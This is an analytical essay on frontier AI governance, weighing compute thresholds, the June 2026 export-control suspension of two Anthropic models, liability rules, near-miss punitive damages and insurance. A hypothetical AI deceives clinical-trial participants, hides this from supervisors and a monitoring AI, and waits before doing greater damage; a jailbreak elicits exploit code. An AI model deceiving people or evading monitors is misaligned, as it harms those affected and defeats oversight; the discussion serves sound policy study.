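Erosion matters less if the aim is to make the first developer of a new capability stop and test it, because that developer will often need a large run. But the advantage may not last long. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* predicts that capabilities will be widely available, without restrictions, less than a year after they appear at the frontier, because open models small enough for a personal computer trail the best models by only a short time.

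### Capability that training compute does not measure

A compute threshold would miss models whose abilities do not come mainly from a large training run, even if a regulator lowered it every year. Until recently, developers used about 100 times as much compute on pre-training, when a language model learns to predict text, as on post-training, which refines its behaviour. Around September 2024, they found much better ways to use reinforcement learning in post-training, by rewarding a model for solving problems. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that these methods cut the pre-training compute needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training can match the result while spending only $20 million on pre-training and the same amount on post-training.

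Epoch AI believes this is why OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was better at many tasks. If OpenAI had followed its earlier pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary, since developers would soon exhaust the easy gains from post-training and return to larger runs. In the meantime, training compute was a poor guide to ability. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more compute than most leading models of its time without clearly outperforming them.

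A model's abilities also depend on the computation it uses when answering a question. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, uses OpenAI's o1 as an example. With more time to think, o1 performs better on many tasks, although its training compute stays the same. OpenAI released it in September 2024, the same month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

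Training compute is also becoming harder to define. If a large model generates the training data for a small one, regulators must decide whether to count the compute used to produce that data. They face similar questions about failed runs and about models that continue learning after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such questions can be answered, but states could answer them differently, and developers would have a reason to design their training to stay just below the threshold.

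Compute controls can also miss distillation, in which a developer sends a trained model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train its own model. The new model can acquire some of the original's abilities in a much smaller training run, so a threshold that counts only that run may not cover it. Chip controls do not stop distillation if the developer can query the original model over the internet. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way.

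Some dangerous models, such as specialised military systems, may never need much compute. Other dangers depend on who uses a model and how. In June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. A compute threshold would treat the two identically, although Mythos would be much more useful to a criminal.

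### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that frontier AI law should cover large developers instead of individual models. Duties would begin once a company's annual spending on AI research and development, or on compute, passed a set amount. They estimate that there are five to ten American frontier developers. The rules could cover everything such a company does, including how it protects its algorithmic secrets and whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems. Ball (2025) had made a similar argument a few months earlier in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, pointing out that developers change their models almost weekly, so "the model" is an unstable thing to regulate.

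OpenAI's spending shows the advantage of a threshold based on research spending over one based on the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, although the figures are uncertain. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs. In 2025, OpenAI would have seemed to need less attention under a final-run threshold but more under a spending threshold.

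The weakness of a spending threshold is that it deliberately leaves out small developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan aim their proposal at frontier systems and do not claim that it deals with narrow ones. But a small company with a dangerous biological model would escape regulation under such a threshold, and it could not pay for the harm the model caused.

There is also a case for keeping compute as a simple first filter. Most supporters of SB 1047 treated its threshold as only a rough proxy for the next generation of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws often rely on proxies and that nobody has yet found a model property that works better. A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, but testing for dangerous abilities requires a model that is at least partly trained. Regulators could therefore use compute to decide which models to test, and use the test results to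 decide which duties apply.

Using a compute threshold to decide which models to test addresses the complaint that thresholds burden harmless large models, because testing can release those models from further duties. It doesn't help with o1-mini, because models below the threshold are not tested. A law could also cover large developers' smaller models by adding a trigger based on developer size, but small models from small developers would still be exempt.

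### Checking where chips are and what they do

To enforce a compute rule against someone who wants to break it, inspectors need to know where the chips are and what they are computing. They could check location by having a chip answer a coded message from a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow answer proves little, because ordinary network delays could explain it. The method also fails if the owner can extract the chip's secret key and answer from another machine.

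A chip's location does not show who is using it, because a foreign customer can rent a chip that never leaves an American data centre. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the US export control agency has long held that using cloud software remotely is not an export. In mid-2026 Congress was still considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would authorise the agency to regulate remote access to controlled items.

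Finding out what a chip is computing is harder. An inspector wants to know whether a cluster is running one huge training job or thousands of small ones, while the owner wants to keep code, data and customers private. Sastry and colleagues discuss monitoring that preserves this privacy, an international register of chips, and systems that require several parties to approve a risky run. They wrote in 2024 that some compute-governance ideas were being piloted while others still needed fundamental research. Efficiency gains make monitoring harder, particularly if AI systems begin to automate AI research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that monitoring must either cover a large amount of compute from the start or expand over time.

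### The June 2026 suspension

The US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 through a Commerce Department letter to Anthropic, not through controls on chips or training compute. The episode is therefore evidence about ex ante controls, and export controls in particular, but not about compute thresholds.

The letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, three days after the release. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including people living in the United States and the company's own employees. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real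 time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the letter as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

The government had to prove very little before it acted. It used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to a single company that it now needs a licence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter did not explain the security concern in detail and that officials had given only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the export control agency later told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and none was required.

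The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but if it is right, the order withheld an ability that attackers could easily get elsewhere.

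The legal basis was also doubtful. The Commerce Department relied partly on a rule about foreign military intelligence in certain countries, but applied the restriction to foreign nationals from all countries. The Harvard Law Review essay questions whether answering a user's prompt counts as "releasing" a model's technology, because the user never sees the weights or source code. The department might reply that distillation lets users extract the model's abilities anyway. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June, after 11 days without Fable 5.

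On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected American organisations, around 100 according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The company had also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. A lawsuit could hardly have produced these changes in 18 days, and there might have been no lawsuit without an injured victim.

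Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. This kind of control works only while a company runs the model on servers it can switch off. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the government could not have used its letter to recall copies already downloaded.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Ball calling the order "cartoonish", while the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous its models were. Nobody can observe the attacks that would have happened without the order, so its benefit is unknown. The order hurt customers immediately, and a prior control does not normally come with compensation for people it restricts by mistake.

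Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a fair and transparent process set out in law. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, in October 2026 the company was privately promoting a bill that would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge that there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The evidence Anthropic describes from June would probably not meet that standard, and neither would a correct early warning that officials could not yet prove.

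## What liability can deter and where its incentives fail

A liability claim starts with an injury, so it can reach harms that no regulator wrote a rule about. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School, describes the first large group of American lawsuits over general-purpose AI models. The claimants allege that chatbots encouraged users to kill themselves and, in one case, confirmed the delusions of a man who then killed his mother. In January 2026 the chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed to settle five such cases, after a federal court had refused to dismiss one of them. A limit on training compute does not address how a chatbot should answer a suicidal teenager, and it cannot compensate victims as settlements and damages do.

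Liability tracks the size of the risk without anyone having to measure it in advance. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) compares AI with climate change. Governments can tax carbon because they know roughly how much damage each tonne does, but lawsuits work badly because nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Weil thinks the risk from an AI training run is very hard to estimate, but that people can often trace harm to a specific system once it occurs. Galle argues that rough categories are enough for a tax on risk, and would probably dispute that the risk is so hard to estimate.

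Liability also lets the developer choose its own precautions. A company that expects to pay for accidents gains from any precaution that costs less than the damages it avoids, while a testing rule gives it no reason to go beyond the required tests. Weil expects this to matter most where good safety methods do not exist yet, because a regulator cannot require a method that nobody has discovered. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that an industry may find it harder to influence courts across many states than one central agency.

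### Negligence or strict liability

Negligence is the only kind of liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law, and Weil considers it too narrow. When a driver hits a pedestrian, the court considers whether he was speeding or texting, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil expects courts to treat AI developers the same way. Releasing a model at all may be unreasonable if the developer's engineers know that its safeguards are unlikely to hold. Even then, a developer that ran all the standard tests will probably escape liability if a criminal gets around the safeguards to operate a huge scam.

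Weil would therefore have courts add frontier AI development to the short list of abnormally dangerous activities. An activity belongs on the list if it is uncommon and remains very risky even when people do it carefully. Weil argues that building powerful systems that nobody fully understands meets both conditions. The developer would then pay for any foreseeable harm that resulted from the activity's dangerous nature, and courts would no longer have to decide what reasonable care means in a field that is still developing its safety methods.

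Ramakrishnan defends negligence law. He thinks a court can already find that releasing a model was careless in itself if nobody could release it without posing an unreasonable risk. Courts rarely question a decision to drive because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving, but society has not accepted the release of systems that may well do harm in ways nobody can predict.

Strict liability also faces obstacles in existing law. Courts have generally refused to apply the rule for abnormally dangerous activities to companies that sell dangerous things rather than use them. Under one influential statement of the law, an activity in common use cannot qualify as abnormally dangerous, and dangerous AI capabilities are likely to become more common. A legislature could remove both obstacles.

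Ramakrishnan's main objection would still apply under such a statute. Suppose a user asks for computer code that could help either an attacker or a defender. A developer that must pay for every misuse has a strong reason to refuse, even if this user is probably harmless and the code would be valuable. Weil answers that governments should reward socially valuable AI with subsidies. But a general subsidy does not change the developer's reason to refuse this request. The government would have to subsidize specific capabilities in specific circumstances, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any legislature will design such a scheme. He has the better argument here, at least for everyday uses. His argument is weaker for a capability such as designing new pathogens, where society may want the developer to refuse nearly everyone.

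He also argues that negligence works better when the harm could exceed the developer's assets. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of harm and can choose between three safety programmes. The last two columns of the table below follow from his figures.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of the harm | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Expected cost to society |
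|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme. If courts instead apply a negligence rule and reliably demand the advanced programme, a developer that adopts it spends $50 million and owes nothing after an accident, so it complies. If courts demanded the comprehensive programme, complying would cost $200 million, and a developer that cares only about money would do better to adopt the basic programme and risk bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan thinks the negligence rule also gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, but these figures do not support that for such a developer. The comprehensive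 programme would be its cheapest choice only if it had more than $30 billion of assets, compared with $37.5 billion under strict liability. Negligence therefore reduces the problem of developers that cannot pay, but does not solve it.

Ramakrishnan suggests bringing negligence law closer to strict liability. A jury could infer carelessness from a model's behaviour alone if the same behaviour by a person would be a crime or a serious civil wrong. The victim would not have to find an expert willing to testify against the industry, which may be difficult when many experts used to work for the developers or depend on them for access to models.

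### Punitive damages for near misses

Neither rule makes a developer pay for a catastrophe that would bankrupt it. This is a serious gap if, as Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large to compensate. Weil's near-miss damages would make developers pay before such a disaster happens.

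He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or pressures people into taking part, and it hides this from its human supervisors and from a weaker AI system that monitors it. The participants become seriously ill and sue. The operators did not want the system to behave this way, and they were fortunate that its misbehavior came to light in a single drug trial. A more patient system might have behaved well until it could do far more damage.

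The court would calculate the award in five steps:

1. It awards compensatory damages for the harm that occurred. In Weil's example, 100 participants lose $100,000 each, or $10 million in total.
2. It estimates the chance that deploying the system would have caused an uninsurable catastrophe, and how large the loss would have been. Weil supposes a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion loss.
3. It multiplies the two, which gives an expected loss of $2 billion.
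4. It divides that figure by the chance that the same conduct would lead to a near miss and a successful lawsuit.
5. It adds the result to the compensatory damages.

Weil leaves out the fourth step in his own figures. He awards each participant $20 million in punitive damages, or $2 billion in total, which is the right amount only if a near miss was certain. If the chance of one was 10 per cent, the developer's expected bill would be only $200 million for a risk valued at $2 billion, so the award should have been $20 billion.

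In a second, hypothetical example, a developer's conduct carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, so the expected loss is $1 billion. The rarer near misses are, the larger the award needed to make the developer take account of that expected loss, assuming that every near miss ends in a judgment.

| Chance of a near miss | Near misses per catastrophe | Punitive award needed |
|---|---|---|
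| 50% | 5,000 | $2 billion |
| 10% | 1,000 | $10 billion |
| 1% | 100 | $100 billion |
| 0.1% | 10 | $1 trillion |

Suppose a $400 million precaution would prevent both the near miss and the catastrophe. If the near miss has a 10 per cent chance of happening and would cause $10 million of harm, compensatory damages alone cost the developer an expected $1 million, so it will not take the precaution. An additional $10 billion award for the near miss would raise the expected cost by $1 billion, and the developer would then take the precaution.

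The method fails if the developer can prevent the near miss without preventing the catastrophe. For example, it might train a system to stop telling small, detectable lies without making it any more trustworthy. In the constructed example, if the chance of a near miss falls from 10 to 1 per cent and courts keep the award at $10 billion, the expected bill falls from $1 billion to $100 million while the catastrophic risk stays the same. Courts could raise the award to $100 billion, but a developer with $20 billion would still expect to lose only $200 million. Weil concedes in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that developers might do this, and he wants the damages formula to depend heavily on whether preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. That would discourage superficial fixes, but a court would need to know why the system failed, and even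 its developer may not know.

Current law would block most such awards. Courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and Weil accepts that victims could rarely prove either in an AI case. Courts have also been reluctant, on due process grounds, to approve awards that are a high multiple of compensatory damages, although he notes that some precedents support them. The multiple in his clinical trial example is 200. In the constructed example, with $10 million of actual harm, it is 1,000 for the $10 billion award and 10,000 for the $100 billion award.

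Weil thinks state courts, state legislatures or Congress could drop the malice requirement. He prefers legislation, because the threat changes behaviour only if developers know about it before they act. The limit on multiples is harder to remove, because it comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process, which a statute cannot simply override.

A jury would also have to quantify a disaster that never happened. Weil replies that any policy to reduce AI risk depends on a similar estimate, and that a jury at least has a real failure to study. This is only partly convincing, because a regulator can set a compute threshold that is wrong by a factor of ten and still require sensible tests, but a jury that makes the same mistake turns a $10 billion award into $100 billion.

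### Can AI developers pay?

Trout examined whether frontier developers could pay a sudden $20 billion liability, roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover for one company. In mid-2025 he judged that the bill was extremely unlikely to bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, each with net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not pay. He thought Anthropic might survive by raising more money, was unsure about OpenAI, and considered xAI safer because Elon Musk backed it and it had a huge supercomputer.

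The two leading start-ups have grown much larger since then. Trout put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion, while Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that it had passed $65 billion. He used a $300 billion valuation for OpenAI, and Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that the company was seeking investment at about $1.4 trillion. A $20 billion judgment now looks much less likely to bankrupt either company.

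However, victims cannot collect damages from a company's valuation. It reflects what investors expect the company to earn, and those expectations could collapse after an accident that leads to a huge award. Much of a young AI company's value lies in its algorithms and staff. Creditors may struggle to sell the algorithms, and the staff can leave for a competitor because California does not enforce non-compete clauses.

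If a court can collect at most $20 billion and there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, Weil's awards can account for a catastrophe costing up to $20 trillion. With ten near misses for every catastrophe, the limit is $200 billion. The limit depends equally on ability to pay and the frequency of near misses, and nobody has a good estimate of that frequency.

Trout concludes that competition, more than inability to pay damages, leads frontier developers to take too little care. They are racing for a market that their leaders consider historically important, and for a start-up the danger of falling behind is more immediate than the danger of a rare disaster. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. If he is right, larger damages will also achieve less than Weil expects,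 whereas refusing a developer a licence or chips restrains it whatever its founder's attitude to risk.

Liability can even make a developer less careful. Suppose a company has already caused more harm than it can pay for, but the case will take years to reach judgment. Ramakrishnan points out that the company has little left to lose, so it may gamble on a risky new model that could earn enough to save it. A government could prevent this by suspending the company's licence or access to computing power during the case.

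### Harms with no warning or no claimant

Weil acknowledges that his proposal is limited when a system is likely to cause no harm before it causes a catastrophe, because there is no near miss to punish. In that case, he would consider requiring government approval before release, as for new medicines. A compute threshold can help here because it can trigger testing before anyone gets hurt, but only for models above the threshold.

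Some harms have no obvious claimant. If AI-generated propaganda affects an election, no voter can show a loss that a court would compensate. Van der Merwe and colleagues would require developers to take precautions against election interference. A compute threshold could determine which developers have this duty, but people can produce propaganda with models far below the threshold.

Other harms follow too indirectly from a developer's conduct for courts to hold it liable. In one of Weil's examples, Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it and move closer to the frontier, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead, and its next system injures someone. No court would make Meta pay for that injury. Chip controls might slow the Chinese laboratories, and a limit on large training runs would apply to every covered developer, whoever started the race. Neither would stop Meta from publishing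 the model, so Weil suggests that governments may need to regulate open release directly.

Liability gives developers too little reason to fund safety research that benefits the whole industry. One developer can pay for a discovery that makes every developer's systems safer, but it cannot charge the others for it. Strict liability encourages a company to fund research only to the extent that the research reduces its own expected damages. Trout observes that competition pushes developers to fix problems that customers notice, such as chatbots that invent facts, but not rare catastrophic ones. He cites a survey in which about 70 per cent of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. Compute controls can give researchers more time by slowing development, but they do not fund the research. Weil proposes prizes and public funding for it.

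Ramakrishnan adds a problem missing from Weil's list. Liability can discourage developers from looking for danger, because a company that investigates its model creates evidence for people who may later sue it. This applies to any developer that expects to pay damages, whether under negligence or strict liability. The problem is particularly worrying for AI because most of the people able to discover the risks work for the developers. Weil's awards could make it worse, since a memo warning of catastrophe would help claimants prove that the risk existed and that the company knew about it.

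Legislators could increase damages for developers that failed to investigate their risks, or make executives personally liable if the company had not hired independent evaluators before a disaster. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would be enough. He wants a law that requires developers to investigate their risks and gives outsiders the power to check that they have. In 2024 he wrote that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared, but he changed his mind as they began to emerge.

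### Foreign defendants and governments

A victim in one country may have to sue a developer in another. Ha-Chi Tran's *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* gives the example of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. Even this small dispute, which the mayor did not pursue, raised questions about which country's courts could hear it and which country's law applied.

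Cases involving several companies are more complicated. Suppose a firm in Southeast Asia uses an openly released American model to build a medical chatbot, and the chatbot gives patients dangerous advice. The patients can sue the local firm, but it may have little money. It is legally unsettled whether the American developer shares responsibility. Countries also differ in how much compensation they allow and how well their courts work, so patients with the same injury in different countries could receive very different amounts.

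A victim who wins in court may still not be paid. If the developer has no substantial assets in the country where the harm occurred, the victim must persuade a court elsewhere to enforce the judgment. Weil proposes treaties under which countries, above all the United States and China, would enforce each other's AI judgments, but he concedes that this may not be feasible. Strict rules in one country could also lead developers to move to another.

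International agreements on nuclear accidents offer a possible model for AI. They hold the reactor's operator liable without proof of fault and send all claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened. Tran doubts that an AI agreement could easily copy this. A reactor has one operator in one place, whereas an AI system may involve a developer, a company that adapted the model and thousands of businesses that use it. If a small local business were liable for everything, victims would have nobody able to pay them. China, a major producer of nuclear power, is outside the nuclear agreements, and Tran expects its rivalry with the United States to make an AI agreement even harder to reach.

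Chip controls avoid these problems because they do not depend on a foreign court's cooperation, but they do not help a victim who has a judgment and cannot collect it.

Governments are harder to control with either liability or compute controls. Even a government that gives up its immunity from lawsuits pays damages with taxpayers' money. Export controls can slow a rival state's projects, but a government is unlikely to deny chips to its own army or intelligence services. Weil suggests that official uses of AI will need other safeguards, including "law-following AI", which is designed to obey the law even when the official using it does not.

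## What insurance adds and how much it can cover

A developer pays for insurance before any harm happens. To get cover, it must first go through underwriting, in which the insurer estimates how likely a claim is and how large it could be. The insurer can then charge a riskier developer more, require safeguards, audit the developer during the year or refuse to insure it. It can also reject a claim if the developer broke the terms of the policy, for example through gross negligence.

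Insurers already use these tools in other industries. Trout gives the example of car insurers, which adjust premiums to a driver's record and use devices that track how people drive. Cyber insurers often refuse to cover a company unless it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires staff to prove their identity with more than a password. Insurers have a financial reason to make customers safer, even though safer customers need less insurance, because once they have sold a policy they keep whatever they do not pay out. Safer customers also let an insurer offer lower premiums and win business from competitors.

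Suppose an insurer sells each developer $500 million of cover for one year. A careful developer has a 2 per cent chance of a loss that uses up the whole limit, and a careless one has a 6 per cent chance. The expected payout is $10 million for the careful developer and $30 million for the careless one. If the insurer can tell them apart and charges those amounts, a developer saves $20 million in premiums by spending $8 million on care.

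Suppose the insurer cannot tell careful developers from careless ones. If half its customers are careful, it charges everyone $20 million. A developer that stops taking care saves $8 million and pays the same premium as before. As others do the same, the premium rises towards $30 million, but no developer can lower its own premium by being careful. Without insurance, a developer that could pay the full damages would have taken care, because spending $8 million on care reduces its expected damages by $20 million. Moral hazard has therefore made the public less safe than it would have been without insurance.

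The insurer could respond with a deductible, but in this example it would have to exceed $200 million before taking care was worth its cost to the developer. It may be easier to make a particular precaution a condition of cover, because the insurer then only has to check for that precaution rather than measure the developer's overall risk.

These incentives depend on the developer owing damages. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Liability and Insurance Comments*, list several reasons why it might not owe them: gaps in existing law, new safe harbours, federal laws that override state liability, and weak enforcement. If courts made developers pay for only one in ten of the losses in the example, the accurate premiums would be $1 million with care and $3 million without it. Care would still cost $8 million but would save only $2 million in premiums.

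A liability insurer pays when its client is liable, so it can save money by helping the client avoid blame as well as accidents. Trout considers this the most serious way regulation by insurance can fail, and he favours strict liability because it leaves less to argue about in court. Courts judging negligence look at what the rest of an industry does. A single insurer covering the whole industry would therefore help every client reach the usual standard, but it would have less reason to fund research that raised the standard. If governments expect insurers to supervise developers, these incentives are a reason against the negligence rule that Ramakrishnan prefers.

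### When insurance makes an industry safer

Trout argues that insurance can lead companies to take better care than they would under liability and market pressure alone. Whether it does depends on what companies get wrong without insurance and whether insurers can correct those mistakes.

He sees the most room for improvement in preventing catastrophes that hurt people other than the developer's customers, because competition does little to prevent these. The developer willing to move fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger. One company's disaster could also turn the public against the whole industry, as Three Mile Island did with nuclear power. Yet each company would rather let its competitors pay for prevention. An insurer that covers every company gains from preventing an accident at any of them.

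The evidence that insurers can do this is mixed. Trout cites studies in which insurance for frequent, minor pollution at best helped slightly and sometimes made companies less careful. Insurance for catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, appears to have made them safer. In an American study of car insurance, safer drivers were more likely to accept monitoring in return for a possible discount, and they became a further 30 per cent safer once they were monitored.

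Insurers also work harder on a few large policies than on many small ones. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. Specialised insurers tend to do well, especially mutuals, which belong to their policyholders. Insurers struggle with harms that appear decades later, such as asbestos disease, and with deliberate crime. Their weakness with crime is serious for AI, because many of the feared catastrophes begin with someone misusing a model.

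Trout uses these findings to compare two laws that would make AI companies buy insurance.

| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that deploy AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | A wide variety, many of them small and frequent | Named catastrophes, such as biological attacks and the failure of critical infrastructure |
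| Required limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may exclude catastrophes | Insurers may not exclude the named catastrophes |
| Who may provide cover | Almost any insurer, including a developer's own subsidiary | Insurers with a high financial rating that are independent of the developer |

He expects several insurers to compete for customers under the broad mandate. They would make only a modest effort to assess the risk, because they could adjust premiums as claims came in. They would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. The largest technology companies would use pure captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A captive satisfies the law but has little power to overrule its parent.

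Under the narrow mandate, one claim could ruin the insurer, so it would have to work out how a disaster might happen and what would prevent it without waiting for claims data. Trout doubts that ordinary insurers would offer this much cover. He would encourage developers to form a mutual and threaten that, if they didn't, he would make insurers form a joint underwriting association, in which they share the risk.

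A $2 billion policy adds little to what victims could collect from a large developer. A developer with $20 billion of assets and that policy could pay $22 billion, far short of the $70 billion needed in the earlier worked example. Trout agrees that insurers would do little about large developers' inability to pay. The case for his mandate therefore rests on the insurer's inspections and conditions, backed by the threat of refusing cover. But he also says it would be "a pyrrhic victory" if AI development stopped because nobody would insure it. Developers may not take the threat seriously if they know the government shares that view.

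Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that offers AI liability insurance. He says he finished the research before joining and that the company did not pay for it. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which Trout wrote with Dattani and Kvist, argues for a similar approach. Dattani and Kvist co-founded AIUC. A mandate could bring the company business, although developers would own the mutual Trout prefers.

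### The cyber insurance record

Cyber insurance covers losses from hacking and similar incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that cyber insurers did little to make their clients more secure. The paper treats this as a warning for AI, because cyber insurers also had to cover a new technology that kept changing.

Cyber insurers lacked data on incidents from the start. American companies had to report breaches of personal data, but they could keep most other incidents secret, and those that feared lawsuits or bad publicity did. Early policies therefore mainly covered data breaches.

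Insurers also found it hard to judge individual clients. They usually sent long questionnaires instead of inspecting a company's systems. A client could truthfully answer that it used encryption without revealing that it had set the encryption up badly. Insurers could have used more accurate methods, but they worried that intrusive checks would drive clients to competitors. They set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so better security often earned no discount, as in the example above where careful and careless developers pay the same premium.

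Past claims were a poor guide because attackers changed their methods. In 2019 and 2020, insurers faced an unexpected surge of claims for ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Insurers doubled or tripled premiums for many clients, but too late to encourage them to prepare for the attacks.

Insurers could not always learn from those claims which defences worked. The lawyers they provided to oversee investigations sometimes did not want anyone to record or share the findings, in case they became evidence in a lawsuit, so insurers did not always find out which safeguards a client had in place when the attack happened.

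Schwarcz and Wolff expect many AI risks to be even harder, because insurers may not know which incidents involved AI, few insurers employ people who can audit a model, and experts disagree about which safeguards work. They make an exception for visible and frequent accidents, such as crashes of self-driving cars. For most other AI risks, they want governments to require incident reports first. They blame the poor cyber data partly on officials who assumed for two decades that insurers would collect it.

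Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, accepts many of these criticisms but is more hopeful. He notes that cyber insurers now scan clients' systems continuously, often with help from cloud providers, and agree on some basic requirements. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard.

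Trout also argues that cyber insurers priced the market as a whole fairly well. Insurers usually aim to pay out 40 to 60 per cent of premiums in claims, a share called the loss ratio. In his 2025 paper, Trout puts the cyber loss ratio at 32.4 per cent in 2017, even though the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion that year. The ratio rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 and later returned to its earlier level. Trout attributes the rise to criminals exploiting the sudden move to remote work during the pandemic.

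Good loss ratios show that cyber insurers made money, but they don't show that clients became more secure. Trout concedes that the ratios reveal little about how accurately insurers priced individual clients' risk, and that insurers stayed profitable partly by excluding or limiting catastrophic losses. The pandemic also cannot explain the ransomware claims that Schwarcz and Wolff date to 2019.

Trout's third argument is that crude premiums can still slow the AI race. If premiums rise with how widely a developer deploys its models, wider deployment costs more, even if careful and careless developers pay the same rate. But the charge might be too small to matter. If the annual premium were 10 per cent of the coverage limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, about 0.3 per cent of the $65 billion in annualised revenue that Reuters reported for Anthropic in August 2026.

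Trout also notes that AI is easier to test than nuclear power was in its early years. An insurer can cheaply try to make a model fail before anyone files a claim. Such tests can measure how often a customer service chatbot invents a refund policy, but they are much less useful for estimating the yearly chance that someone will use a model to start an epidemic.

Test results also go out of date. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. At that rate, that length would grow eightfold during a one-year policy. AIUC led the report, whose contributors also include employees of insurers, brokers, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic.

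### Which AI losses can insurers cover?

Whether insurers can cover a risk depends on more than its size. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assess insurability using six criteria adapted from a 1982 list. They apply these criteria to 55 kinds of AI threat and compare those threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They report having no financial interest in the insurers they discuss.

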